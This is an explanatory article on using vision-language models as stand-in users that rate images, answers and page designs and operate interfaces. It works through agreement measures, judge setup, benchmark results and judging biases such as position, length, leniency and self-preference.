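# Vision-Language Models as Simulated Users: Judging Images, Designs and On-Screen Tasks, and Operating Interfaces

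## What it means for a model to stand in for a user

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and produces text. Since 2023, researchers and product teams have used these models in place of people to rate pictures, written answers, page designs and recordings of software at work. They have also had the models use websites and apps to test a design before real customers see it. Both are forms of offline evaluation, which means testing a system or design without exposing real users to it.

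A team at an online shop might have two versions of its checkout page and no test participants. The team sends a model screenshots of both and asks which page a first-time customer would find easier. The model picks page B, citing the earlier display of the delivery cost. The team then gives the model control of a browser, a test account and a dummy payment card, and instructs it to buy a pair of socks on each page. The model completes the order on page A but gets stuck at the address form on page B, because the error message is below the visible part of the screen. The team now has to decide how much weight to give the model's preference for page B and its failed purchase there.

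### Two roles

In the first half of that story, the model is a rater, or judge. It scores, compares, or gives a pass or fail to things it did not make and does not interact with. In the second half, it is an interface user, operating the page through screenshots, clicks and typing, as a computer-use agent does. A "simulated user" is a model that plays the part of a person using a product by taking actions, answering questions about the product, or both.

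| | Rater | Interface user |
|---|---|---|
| Receives | An image, a pair of screenshots or a recording; a question or list of criteria; sometimes a reference answer, meaning a known correct answer for comparison | A task; a working page, seen as screenshots; often a persona, meaning a written profile of the person to imitate |
| Returns | A score, a preference, a ranking, or a pass or fail, usually with reasons | Clicks, scrolls and typed text; a finished or abandoned task; comments or questionnaire answers |
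| Replaces | An annotator, a design reviewer or a survey respondent | A participant in a usability test, or a live visitor |

The same system can both operate an interface and judge it. In *Training Computer Use Agents to Assess the Usability of Graphical User Interfaces*, Gao, Reinecke and colleagues (2026) had agents explore copies of well-known websites for up to 50 actions and then give each site a usability score from 0 to 100. Each agent based its score on its own trajectory, the record of its screenshots, actions and stated reasoning, so any misclicks it made also fed into the score.

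### From text judges to GPT-4V and its successors

Language models first served as judges of text alone. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) wanted to compare chatbots on open-ended questions, whose answers no simple program can check. They had GPT-4 read two answers and choose the better one, then compared its choices with about 3,000 votes from 58 people, mostly graduate students. GPT-4 agreed with these people about as often as they agreed with one another, and "LLM-as-a-judge" became a common way to evaluate language models. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) describes another method from 2023, G-Eval, which gave GPT-4 explicit criteria and a form to fill in.

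A text-only judge can assess a picture or a web page only from a description. Most automatic measures that did take images returned a similarity score for one image and one piece of text, with no reasons and no way to set criteria. OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) system card* (September 25, 2023) introduced a version of GPT-4 that accepts images from users, so a judge could now receive a picture together with written grading instructions.

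Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *GPT-4V(ision) as a Generalist Evaluator for Vision-Language Tasks*, tried this within months. In one example, GPT-4V rated captions for a frame from the film *The Prince of Egypt*. It gave the correct title 92 points out of 100. It gave "The Prince of China" 55, explaining that the setting and clothing did not fit, and the human rater also gave 55. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *MLLM-as-a-Judge*, then tested eleven models on a larger scale, with scoring, paired comparison and ranking as separate tasks.

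GPT-4V is no longer available. By April 2025, developers who called its preview version were getting a "model not found" error, and merefield (2025), in *Has GPT-4 Vision Preview been replaced or removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, advised switching to GPT-4o. OpenAI will also shut down GPT-5 on December 11, 2026 and the remaining versions of GPT-4o on January 14, 2027. OpenAI's *Changelog* recommends the GPT-6.2 family for production use.

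Several kinds of model now stand in for users. Large commercial models with image input do much of the rating. In *AltRA-Test*, Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini 3.1 Pro and two GPT-5.6 models as image judges, alongside small downloadable models such as Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5-VL. For operating interfaces, developers have also trained models specifically on screens and mouse actions, such as EvoCUA and GUI-Owl-1.5, both in the study by Gao and colleagues. Much of the published evidence on judges still concerns GPT-4V and its contemporaries, so the first thing to check about any agreement figure is which model produced it.

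### Why teams replace people, and what they assume

Researchers usually use models in place of people because models are cheaper and faster. Zheng and colleagues called human evaluation "exceptionally slow and costly", and Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, add that models do not tire. Models can also supply far more verdicts. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, collected about 541,000 from 21 models judging text in five weeks, while Gao and colleagues collected 510 from 17 designers.

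The saving comes from running many copies at once without recruiting anyone. The agents don't always get through pages faster than people do. The designers in that study spent about 55 seconds on a pair of websites, while the agents needed about five seconds per step, so a full 50-step session on a single site took around four minutes.

Product teams in particular have two further reasons to use a model. They can find a broken checkout without losing orders, whereas a live experiment shows paying customers a page that may be worse. They can also rerun the same model with the same prompt after every design change, whereas a human participant would already have learned the page.

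Repeatability has limited value, though, because a model can repeat an error as consistently as a correct answer. Norman and colleagues found two judges, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, that gave nearly the same verdicts on every rerun but had a marked position bias, a tendency to prefer an option because of where it appears in the prompt. Across pairs shown in both orders, Qwen 3 8B favored one position about 69% of the time, compared with 50% for an unbiased judge. Repeatability also depends on how long the vendor keeps the model available. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, and after the retirement any comparison with older results needs a new check.

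Using a model in place of a user assumes that it is a fair substitute, but what this means depends on the role. When the model rates something, we assume that its verdicts match those of the relevant people. When it operates an interface, we make the much stronger assumption that it has difficulty at the same points as people and succeeds where they do.

There is little reason to take the stronger assumption for granted, since most developers train computer-use agents to complete tasks, not to behave like customers. When Gao and colleagues tested agents on real websites, the agents sometimes tried tasks that needed a login, hit a verification step and reported it as a usability fault, though a person with an account would have had no such problem. The models in that study were also poor raters before any training on usability. Given two copies of a site, one with deliberately added defects,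 they picked the better copy only slightly more often than chance, or less often.

### Measuring agreement on 100 items

Checking either assumption requires comparing the model's output with people's, and the choice of measure greatly affects how closely the two seem to match. Suppose a team has 100 recordings of attempted purchases. People mark 80 as completed and a model judge marks 85, with 75 recordings marked as completed by both.

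| | People pass | People fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge passes | 75 | 10 | 85 |
| Judge fails | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

The **agreement rate** is the share of items on which the judge and the people give the same verdict. They agree on 75 passes and 10 failures out of 100 items, so the rate is 85%.

Some of that agreement would arise even if the judge never looked at the recordings. A judge that handed out 85 passes at random would agree with people on a pass in 0.85 × 0.80 = 68% of cases and on a failure in 0.15 × 0.20 = 3%, or 71% altogether. **Cohen's kappa** corrects for this. It takes the observed agreement *p*ₒ and the chance agreement *p*ₑ and gives the share of the possible improvement over chance that the judge achieves:

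κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ) = (0.85 − 0.71) / (1 − 0.71) ≈ 0.48

A kappa of 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement, so this judge covers slightly less than half the distance.

**Precision** is the share of the judge's passes that people also pass, here 75 of 85, or 88%. **Recall** is the share of people's passes that the judge also passes, here 75 of 80, or 94%. Both are high, but the **false positive rate**, the share of true failures that the judge passes, is 10 of 20, or 50%. A team using this judge to catch broken checkouts will miss half of them, even though its report will show 85% agreement.

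A judge that passes every recording without looking agrees with people 80% of the time and has perfect recall, but its kappa is 0 and its false positive rate is 100%.

For scores on a scale, the appropriate measure is **correlation**, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures whether the judge's scores rise and fall with people's. Pearson correlation measures how close the two sets of scores come to a straight-line relation, while Spearman correlation uses only their order. Neither is affected by a constant offset, so a judge that gives every page exactly ten points more than people do has a correlation of 1 even though all its scores are wrong. The appropriate measure therefore depends on the form of the verdict. Chen and colleagues used correlation for scores, accuracy and recall for paired comparisons, and for rankings a distance that counts the edits needed to turn one order into the other.

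One weakness of kappa is that it falls when one verdict dominates, even if the agreement rate stays the same. If people had passed 50 of the 100 recordings instead of 80, and the judge had still made 10 wrong passes and 5 wrong failures, agreement would still be 85%, but chance agreement would drop to 50% and kappa would rise to 0.70. For this reason, *Fine-Tuning A Large Language Model for Systematic Review Screening* (2026) reports kappa next to a version that adjusts for the balance of verdicts, and *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports it next to the plain agreement rate. Still, the lower kappa partly reflects a worse record on failures, since ten wrong passes among 20 failures give a false positive rate of 50%, compared with 20% among 50 failures. A reader can calculate all of these figures if a study prints the four counts in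 the table, but can't recover the others from an agreement rate alone.

Real studies show similar gaps between agreement and kappa. One medical study in the review *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) had 80% agreement and a kappa of 0.59. On the chatbot comparisons from 2023, Norman and colleagues found that judges with about 85% agreement had a kappa of about 0.48, matching the invented example. Chance explains only part of this second gap, because the agreement rate excludes items that people called a tie.

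### Why agreement between people is the yardstick

A shop's order records show whether a payment went through, but no record shows which checkout page is easier to use. That depends on people's opinions, so a model's judgment can only be checked against theirs, and people disagree. Omar and colleagues point out that even a single human rater would not always match the majority's verdict. A model that agrees with people 70% of the time may be poor or as good as any judge could be, depending on how often two people agree.

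Zheng and colleagues made this comparison. With ties left out, GPT-4 agreed with a human voter 85% of the time, while two human voters agreed with each other 81% of the time. With ties counted, the figures were 66% and 63%. A model can score higher than people on this measure just by choosing what most people prefer, even if it detects nothing they miss. If three of four people prefer page A, a model that also picks A agrees with 75% of them, while only half of the possible pairs of people agree.

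How much people agree depends on the task. The usual measure of agreement among more than two raters is Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as kappa does, and its values of 0 and 1 mean the same as kappa's. In the datasets of Omar and colleagues, alpha was 0.88 for naming the object in a small photograph and 0.87 for rating captions, but only 0.12 for choosing the better of two generated images. Agreement about design is toward the low end. The designers who compared websites for Gao and colleagues reached 0.308, partly because the same model had generated both sites in each pair and they often looked alike.

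A judge's measured agreement with humans also depends on which humans it is compared with. The healthcare review describes a judge that agreed with at least one expert on 83% of items and with the majority of experts on 51%.

Calderon and colleagues developed a formal test that leaves out one human rater at a time and checks whether the model matches the remaining raters at least as well as the absent one did, with some allowance for the model's lower cost. Omar and colleagues replace one rater on a panel with the model and measure whether the panel's agreement falls. In their experiments on text, images, audio and video, models passed in 71 of 201 pairings of model and dataset with a standard prompt, and in 95 with the best prompt for each. Results varied far more by task than by prompt. On caption ratings, where people agree closely, no model passed, although the best of them lowered the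 panel's agreement only from 0.87 to 0.85.

Passing the test means little when human agreement is very low. Below 0.1, even a model that answers at random begins to pass, because there is almost no agreement for it to reduce. Omar and colleagues therefore advise against using the test where human agreement is under 0.2, which rules out the image preferences at 0.12. The team with two checkout pages would do well to have a few colleagues rate the pages independently, and check how well they agree with each other, before asking how well a model agrees with them.

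## Scoring images, captions and answers about images

Once a team has measured how much its human raters agree with each other, it can set up a model judge and compare it with them. The team has to choose the criteria, the form of the verdict, whether to supply a reference answer, whether to ask for reasons, and the output format. Some of these choices change the model's measured agreement with the raters by tens of percentage points.

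### Setting up the judge

The team first writes down the scoring criteria. If it only asks the model for a score from 1 to 100, the model has no rule for whether a sharp picture of the wrong object should score higher than a blurred picture of the right one. For generated images, Zhang and colleagues gave 40 points for relevance to the prompt, 30 for visual clarity and 30 for accurate objects, and had their human raters use the same scheme.

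Criteria can also differ from item to item. In *What Users Leave Unsaid*, Choi, Son and colleagues (2026) collected 653 questions that people had asked about their own pictures in Korean online communities, and gave each a checklist of one to five points. One user had photographed a device above a car's steering wheel and asked what it was for. A good answer had to identify it as a driver monitoring camera and explain that it watches for drowsiness and distraction. The judge marks each point 1, 0.5 or 0, and the answer's score is the average. The marks show which points an answer misses, but every item needs its own list. A model drafted the lists, and seven native speakers checked and rewrote them.

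The verdict can take three forms. In single scoring, the judge sees one output at a time and gives it a number. In pairwise comparison, it sees two outputs for the same prompt and names the better one or calls a tie. In ranking, it receives several outputs at once and puts them in order.

| | Single scoring | Pairwise comparison | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls for 10 outputs | 10 | 45, or 90 with each pair in both orders | 1 |
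| For | Cheap to extend to new outputs; can show that every output is bad | Needs no fixed standard; brings out small differences | Gives a full order in one call |
| Against | Many equal scores; the standard can shift between calls | Cost grows with the square of the number of outputs; does not show whether the winner is any good | Long prompts; an error about one output can upset the whole order |

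A team that needs only the best output can skip most comparisons by running a knockout tournament. *Multimodal RewardBench 2* (Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues, 2025) chose the best of eight outputs this way, in seven matches.

A reference answer helps most when the judge lacks the knowledge to decide alone. One of Zhang and colleagues' prompts asked for a view of Romans in the style of the painter Canaletto. For relevance, GPT-4V gave the image closer to Canaletto's style 30 points out of 40 and the other image 35, while the human rater gave them 35 and 25. The researchers illustrated the difference with a real Canaletto painting they had found through a web search, but GPT-4V did not have that painting. A reference can do harm when many different outputs would be good, because the judge may mark down a good output for not resembling the reference.

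Most evaluators also ask for reasons before the verdict, but more reasoning has not always helped. Chen and colleagues normally had GPT-4V write a short analysis before judging. When they added a three-step analysis of the picture and the instruction, GPT-4V's correlation with human scores fell from 0.557 to 0.299 on ten datasets. The extra steps reduced invented details, but any remaining misreading could affect the verdict. GPT-4V is a 2023 model, and developers now train judges to reason before scoring, as in *Think Before You Score* (2026). Reasons also help people check the judge, especially if they point to something concrete. Choi and colleagues' judge has to copy a line from the answer as evidence for each mark.

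Lastly, the team fixes the output format so that a program can read it. For edited images, *ReasonEdit* (2026) uses reasoning followed by a score on a five-point scale in JSON, a standard text format for data. A prompt also needs rules for awkward cases. *MEMLENS* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of questions about long conversations with pictures, counts only the last clearly stated answer and gives zero to a response that goes back and forth without settling.

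The length of the scale also affects the scores. On a 100-point scale, Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-4V's scores spread more widely than people's. They attributed this to the random sampling in its text generation, which can produce 80, 82 or 85 for the same caption. A five-point scale hides these small differences but gives many outputs the same score.

### One photo, two descriptions

Suppose the online shop wants a model to write descriptions of its product photos. One photo shows three pairs of gray wool socks on a table, and the prompt asks for a one-sentence description for a customer who cannot see it. The shop has two outputs:

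- Description A: "Three pairs of gray wool socks."
- Description B: "Four pairs of soft gray wool socks, neatly folded on a pale wooden table."

The staff prefer A because a customer who expects four pairs and receives three will complain. The shop then calls a judge four times.

| Call | What the judge sees | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Photo and A | 4 out of 5 |
| 2 | Photo and B | 4 out of 5 |
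| 3 | Photo, then A, then B | A is better |
| 4 | Photo, then B, then A | Tie |

The single scores for A and B are the same because the judge took one point off A for giving little detail and one off B for the wrong number.

The shop runs the comparison in both orders because judges can favor an output for its position. Zhang and colleagues combine the two verdicts by counting an output as the winner if the judge chooses it twice, or once with a tie in the other order. Two ties, or one win for each output, count as a tie. Under this rule A wins, and the judge agrees with the staff.

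Other researchers would count the same calls differently. Hu and colleagues treat the two orders as separate verdicts, so the judge would get one match and one miss, or 50%. *AutoRubric-T2I* (Kao, Huo and colleagues, 2026) reports single scores in two ways, so the tie between calls 1 and 2 would count as a miss in its main figure and as half a match in an adjusted one. The same judge and photo can therefore produce 0%, 50% or 100% agreement, and percentages from two studies are comparable only if both treat ties and order the same way.

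The shop could also give the judge a reference answer, "three pairs, gray, wool", or a checklist item for the right number of pairs. The judge would no longer have to weigh a wrong number against extra detail.

### The first tests, in 2023 and 2024

Zhang and colleagues tried GPT-4V on four small tasks in November 2023. For captions, they took 100 captioned images and wrote a second caption for each, changing or removing a detail such as a color, a number or the make of a car. For generated images, they used 70 prompts with two images each. The other two tasks used 30 edited images and 50 Google Maps reviews that came with two to four photos each.

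| Task | Correlation with human scores (Pearson) | Agreement, single scores | Agreement, comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captions | 0.40 for original captions, 0.69 for altered ones | 86% | 95% |
| Generated images | 0.50 for the better image, 0.60 for the worse | 51% | 53% |
| Edited images | 0.43 for following the instruction, 0.39 for realism | – | – |
| Reviews with photos | 0.83 | – | – |

The caption correlations were much higher than those of CLIPScore, an older measure of similarity between an image and a text, which scored 0.16 and 0.10 on the same captions. But one caption in each pair was wrong by design, so the right choice was usually clear. The image pairs were harder, and some took an expert several minutes to decide. Choosing at random among the two images and a tie would give 33% agreement, so 53% is a modest result, and it beats single scoring by only one pair out of 70.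 GPT-4V's two methods agreed with each other on only 41% of the image pairs.

Visual clarity was a particular weakness, with correlations of 0.25 and 0.32. GPT-4V gave full marks to a picture of a cat and two dogs, although a human rater found two of the faces unclear. On the reviews, its scores followed people's closely but were higher on average, at 69 compared with 60. This difference would matter to a team that accepts everything above a fixed score.

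For their larger test, Chen and colleagues took 4,414 image-instruction pairs from 14 datasets, including photographs, charts and mathematics problems. They collected about 17,000 responses from six models. Six of the researchers rated the responses, and eleven models then judged them.

| Judge | Scores: correlation (higher is better) | Comparison: accuracy with ties | Comparison: accuracy without ties | Ranking: edit distance (lower is better) |
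|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 0.490 | 63.6% | 77.3% | 0.361 |
| Gemini | 0.304 | 50.9% | 61.5% | 0.432 |

GPT-4V did best in all three formats. Each format was measured differently, with a correlation, a percentage or an edit distance, so these results don't show which format suits it best. A second test measured all three the same way, by asking human reviewers whether they agreed with each GPT-4V verdict. They agreed with 79% of its comparisons, 70% of its scores and 62% of its rankings.

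Chen and colleagues also had GPT-4V make each judgment six times. It gave the same verdict in more than half of the runs for 68% of comparisons, 61% of scores and 42% of rankings. Part of this difference arises because a comparison has only three possible results, while four outputs can be ranked in 24 ways.

Another of their experiments raises doubts about how much the judge relied on the picture. On a subset of comparisons without ties, GPT-4V agreed with people 86.8% of the time with no image at all, and 87.8% with a written description in its place. The wording of the two responses was often enough to tell which was better. A team can test its own judge by removing the pictures and checking whether agreement with people falls.

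### Why comparison matched people better

To score items, a model has to keep the same idea of what a 3 or a 70 looks like across every call, while to compare two items it only has to notice a difference between them within one prompt. Zhang and colleagues explain their caption results this way and add that people also find direct comparison easier.

Scores also bunch together. In Chen and colleagues' tests, Gemini gave most responses about 4 out of 5 and rarely gave a 1 or a 2. When two outputs get the same score, there is no preference between them to compare with people's preferences.

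Kao and colleagues' results show how much this bunching matters. They tested the same three models in both formats on pairs of generated images from Hu and colleagues' benchmark, then added criteria learned from human choices. The figures are percentages of agreement with people, and the last column gives the result for the better of two sets of learned criteria.

| Judge | Comparison | Single score, ties as misses | Single score, ties as half | Single score with learned criteria |
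|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 59.4 | 26.5 | 58.0 | 62.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 64.1 | 22.4 | 56.9 | 67.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70.8 | 36.6 | 62.1 | 71.4 |

The difference between the two middle columns implies that Qwen3-VL-8B gave both images the same score in 63% of pairs. For this model, ties explain nearly all of the disadvantage of single scoring. For Gemini 3 Flash, comparison still beats single scoring by almost nine points when each tie counts as half a match, so a stronger model does gain something from seeing the images together.

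To learn the criteria, Kao and colleagues took 256 pairs of images with the human choice for each. A model explained every choice, and the explanations became candidate criteria. A regression then kept the criteria that best predicted the choices and gave each one a weight. In use, the judge answers yes or no on each criterion for a single image. The method records not the word itself but the probability *p* that the model assigns to "yes", and adds these up with the weights *w*:

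score = *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*p*ₙ

Because the probabilities can take any value between 0 and 1, two images rarely tie. With these criteria, single scoring did at least as well as plain comparison for all three models, and the computation it needs grows only in proportion to the number of images. The method requires access to the model's probabilities and a small set of human choices.

Ranking is harder for other reasons. The judge has to keep several outputs apart in one long prompt, and Chen and colleagues' format did not allow ties, so the model had to rank even equally good responses one above another. They also found more invented details in rankings than in the other two formats.

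### Judges of generated images and 3D objects

A generated image has to be judged against its prompt, because there is no correct image to compare it with. Similarity measures such as CLIPScore often miss errors in how the parts of an image are combined. For example, they may give a high score to a picture of a blue cube on a red ball when the prompt was "a red cube on a blue ball", because the picture contains the same colors and shapes.

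TIFA, a method from 2023, uses a language model to turn the prompt into questions with expected answers, such as "What color is the cube?" and "red". A second model answers the questions from the image, and the score is the share it gets right. The wrong answers show which parts of the prompt the image missed. The method reveals little about whether the image looks good, because the questions come only from the prompt. VQAScore, from 2024, asks a model one question, whether the image shows what the text describes, and uses the probability of "yes" as the score.

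VIEScore, published in late 2023, has a vision-language model rate an image from 0 to 10 on how well it matches the request and on its visual quality, and give reasons. Each rating is the lowest of its sub-scores. The overall score is the square root of the product of the two ratings, so high visual quality makes up for less of a poor match than it would in a plain average. For example, an image rated 2 for match and 9 for quality scores √18, or about 4.2, while a plain average would give 5.5.

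3D objects pose a further problem because the judge sees only pictures of them and will miss any fault the pictures don't show. In early 2024, researchers tested GPT-4V as a judge of 3D objects generated from text. They showed it two objects at a time, each from several angles, with some views showing the shape of the surface without its colors. GPT-4V compared the objects on separate criteria, including match with the text, physical plausibility and detail. The researchers then converted the results into Elo ratings, which chess uses to estimate players' strength from wins and losses.

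Separate criteria matter because one object can have the better shape and the other the better texture. *Omni-Reward* (2025) is a benchmark that covers 3D objects as well as images, video, audio and text. Each pair of outputs comes with a criterion, and the judge has to predict which output people preferred on that criterion.

Other evaluators use reward models, which developers train on large collections of human preferences to give an image a single score. These models do well on images like their training images. In Kao and colleagues' tests, the reward model HPSv3 agreed with people on 74% of pairs from its own test set but 59% of the pairs from Hu and colleagues.

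A reward model can also fail when a developer uses it to train an image generator. Kao and colleagues trained a generator to raise its score from the reward model HPSv3 and prompted it for a chef's hat hidden behind a snowball. The generator added a person who wasn't in the prompt, and HPSv3 still gave the image a high score.

### How current models compare with people

Hu and colleagues' benchmark has 1,000 pairs for each of four tasks, with outputs from recent generators. They tested 15 general models as judges, showing each pair in both orders. The table gives the percentage agreement with people for four of these models.

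| Judge | Generated images | Edited images | Text and images together | Reasoning about images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 60.3 | 65.0 | 61.5 | 51.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 64.1 | 67.3 | 70.5 | 56.6 |
| GPT-5 | 70.5 | 73.8 | 74.4 | 70.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.4 | 74.9 | 76.4 | 79.5 |

Gemini 3 Pro led on every task. GPT-4o, which many existing benchmarks use as their judge, did little better than chance on the reasoning pairs.

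The older measures also did poorly on generated images, with 51.0% for CLIPScore and 58.3% for VQAScore. VQAScore still did better than the small model it ran on, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which reached only 50.4% when asked directly which image was better, so a narrow question can work better than an open comparison when the judge is weak.

People agreed with one another on more than 95% of the pairs in the first three tasks, but this figure depends on how Hu and colleagues chose the pairs. They had nine models judge each pair and dropped those on which at least 90% of the verdicts matched. Three professional annotators then rated the rest, and the researchers dropped pairs on which the annotators differed widely or had no clear preference. About half of the rated pairs remained. The benchmark therefore contains pairs that are clear to people and hard for models. No judge could come close to 95% where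 people agree as little as they did on Omar and colleagues' image preferences.

The judge's agreement with people also depends on which images a team compares. Gemini 3 Pro agreed with people on 79.7% of image pairs from two different generators, but on only 70.4% of pairs from the same generator. Teams can therefore expect the judge to be more helpful for choosing between generators than for choosing between images from the same generator. Taking a majority vote of nine verdicts improved the results of the GPT and Gemini models that Hu and colleagues tested by only about one percentage point, and didn't improve those of the Qwen3-VL models.

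The first *Multimodal RewardBench*, with 5,211 items, is the closest equivalent for written answers about images. The best judges in its original tests, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reached 72%. Most models did poorly on reasoning and safety.

Several groups have since worked on judges small enough to run in large numbers. In September 2026, *Think Before You Score* reported a 9-billion-parameter model that beat GPT-4.1's 65.8% on Hu and colleagues' generated images. The 4-billion-parameter judge in *ReasonEdit* followed human scores of edited images more closely than any general model in its comparison, although it had the advantage of training on ratings of the same kind.

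The human labels need checking too, because a judge that disagrees with a benchmark is sometimes right. *RubricRM* (2026) had three experts rejudge pairs from GenAI-Bench, an older collection, and kept only the pairs on which all three agreed with the original label.

### Why answers with a key are easier to judge

Judges agree with people much more when each question has a known answer. In *MEMLENS*, models read long conversations with pictures and answer questions such as how many educational board games a family owns. Qwen3-VL-235B grades the replies against a reference answer. Three annotators checked 484 of its verdicts and discussed any disagreement until they reached a consensus. The judge matched that consensus in 93.6% of cases, with a kappa of 0.86.

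The main reason is that the standard answer already contains the information the judge would otherwise have to find in the image. The grading prompt covers the question, the standard answer and the reply, so the judge has to decide whether "four" and "4 games" mean the same thing, without finding the games in a photo. People also agree more readily on such questions than on which of two pictures is better.

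The gap between 93.6% and Gemini 3 Pro's roughly 75% on images still overstates the effect of the answer key. Hu and colleagues removed the pairs that models found easy, while Ren and colleagues checked a mix of random and deliberately difficult items. The judges and the form of the verdict also differed. Image editing allows a cleaner comparison. Whether a sign now has the right words is close to a factual question, and the supplement to the conference version of *Multimodal RewardBench 2* (2026) reports clearly higher agreement on such text-heavy edits, up to 83%, than on general ones.

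Checklists fall between a reference answer and free judgment. In Choi and colleagues' study, four people reviewed the marks GPT-5-mini had given to 250 answers, and the correlation was 0.82. Seeing those marks may have influenced the reviewers, so having them score the answers independently would have been a stricter test. Most of the disagreements came from leniency or from marks awarded for a matching keyword.

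The judge in *MEMLENS* also erred mainly by being too lenient. Of its 31 errors, 29 were wrong answers that it passed and two were right answers that it failed. Ren and colleagues then used fixed rules to regrade 12,234 replies whose correct answer was a number, a date, a choice or another set form. The judge had passed 42.3% of them, and the rules passed 37.8%. The judge had passed about 9% of the replies that the rules rejected, which is its false positive rate if the rules are right. However, the rules can reject a correct answer buried in a long explanation.

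The judge and the rules agreed on 98.5% of sums but only 87.4% of questions about the order of events, where the judge often accepted a sequence that was nearly right. The five best systems were the same under both methods, but three of the judge's top ten dropped out of the top ten under the rules. Teams should use a program to check answers where possible and keep the model for replies that no rule can cover.

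## Biases in how these models judge

A judge's random errors mostly cancel out over hundreds of verdicts. A bias is an error in a consistent direction, so collecting more verdicts does not remove it, and it can change which output is rated higher. Researchers usually isolate a bias by changing one part of the input and comparing the verdicts before and after. For example, reversing the order of two answers should make no difference, while removing the picture should make a large one.

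Like text-only judges, vision-language judges can favor an option because of its position, prefer longer answers or output from their own model family, and be too generous overall. Other biases arise because they have to check text against a picture and often rely on the text alone.

### Position

Researchers measure position bias by showing the judge each pair in both orders. Laskar, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, did this with pairs of answers about images in 25 languages. The table gives some judges' accuracy across both orders and the difference between the two.

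| Judge | Accuracy | Difference between orders, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 68.8% | 5.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 62.2% | 2.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 61.9% | 36.4 |
| InternVL-3.5-2B | 53.6% | 55.9 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 45.0% | 8.2 |

The two smaller Qwen models had similar overall accuracy, but the 4B model was right about 80% of the time in one order and 44% in the other. Among the more accurate commercial models, GPT-5 mini had the smallest gap between orders, while Grok 4.1 Fast had a very large one.

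This measure can miss a bias. If the right answer comes first in half of the pairs, a judge that always picks the first answer is right half the time in either order, so the difference is zero. Counting the pairs in which the judge picks the same position in both orders avoids this problem. *AesRM* (2026) reports that UniRM, a reward model that compares videos, did this in 30% of the pairs in one collection and 10% in another.

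The direction of position bias depends on the model. In *BayesJudge* (2026), a study of text summaries, Claude Haiku 4.5's verdict depended on the order of the summaries in 908 pairs. It chose whichever summary was shown second in 794 of those pairs and whichever was shown first in one. DeepSeek V4 Flash had 142 order-dependent pairs, and its choices were more evenly split between the two positions.

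Position bias also affects single scores, because the prompt lists the possible scores in some order. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that GPT-OSS-20B chose the first option on the list too often, and Gemma 3 27B chose the fifth too often. Rotating the list spread the choices evenly. It also improved agreement with people in 8 of 12 combinations of judge and dataset, and did not clearly reduce agreement in any.

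The standard remedy for position bias in comparisons is to show the judge each pair in both orders, and this also works for two screenshots of a page. It cancels a steady preference for one position but does not help the judge tell the outputs apart. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026) therefore separately lists the pairs whose verdict changes with the order, as comparisons the judge cannot settle.

Averaging the two orders can also make a judge with a position bias look less sensitive to quality than it is. This can distort the ranking when a study combines many judges and gives more weight to the more sensitive ones. In *OSCAR* (2026), Llama 4 Scout's estimated sensitivity after averaging was 54% of the estimate that accounted for its position bias.

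### Length

In *MM-JudgeBias*, Lee, Park and Im (2026) isolated the effect of length by padding 200 responses with filler that left the meaning unchanged. They asked five vision-language models to choose between the original and padded versions, in both orders. The models varied widely, but as a group they were more vulnerable to padding than to a change of order.

Researchers can test a judge for length bias on ordinary answers by comparing its accuracy on pairs where people preferred the longer answer with its accuracy on pairs where they preferred the shorter one. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (Zou, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) reports a gap of 33 points for GPT-4o. Longer answers usually also contain more information, so this gap does not measure the effect of length alone.

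### Leniency

A lenient judge gives higher scores than people do, or passes things they would fail. When Ren and colleagues' judge erred, it was usually too lenient, even with a reference answer. Judges of recorded agent runs also tend to pass too many runs that failed.

In *Multimodal Safety Evaluation of Vision-Language Models in Japanese*, Noe, Suzuki and colleagues (2026) measured how leniently models rate safety. Their prompts are dangerous only when combined with a picture, such as "Should I jump in front of this?" with a photo of a train. Two native Japanese speakers rated 400 replies from five models on a five-point scale, where 1 and 2 mean unsafe, and a third person settled disagreements. GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash then rated the same replies. Without a reference answer, GPT-4o caught only 34% of the unsafe replies and Gemini 32%.

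The researchers also compared each judge's average score with the average human score for each of the five models. The judges had reference answers in the prompt, which should have helped them. The Gemini judge scored every model higher than humans did, by 0.36 to 1.08 points. GPT-4o's average scores ranged from 0.57 points below the human average to 0.85 points above it, and its largest overestimate was for GPT-5, a model from its own family.

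Uneven leniency like GPT-4o's distorts a comparison more than a constant offset does. With these differences, two models that people rate equally could score 1.4 points apart on a five-point scale.

Noe and colleagues' own figures cast some doubt on their claim that GPT-4o's result is a clear case of self-preference. The Gemini judge overrated GPT-5 by 0.90 points, slightly more than GPT-4o did, and GPT-4o overrated one model from another developer by 0.71. Both judges may overrate GPT-5 partly because something in its replies raises their scores more than it raises people's.

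### Favor toward the judge's own family

A model may score its own output highly because it is biased or because the output is good. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (Koyama, Wada and colleagues, 2026) introduces a measure that separates the two. Twelve models each wrote one caption for each of 4,500 images, then rated all 54,000 captions, once with human-written reference captions and once without.

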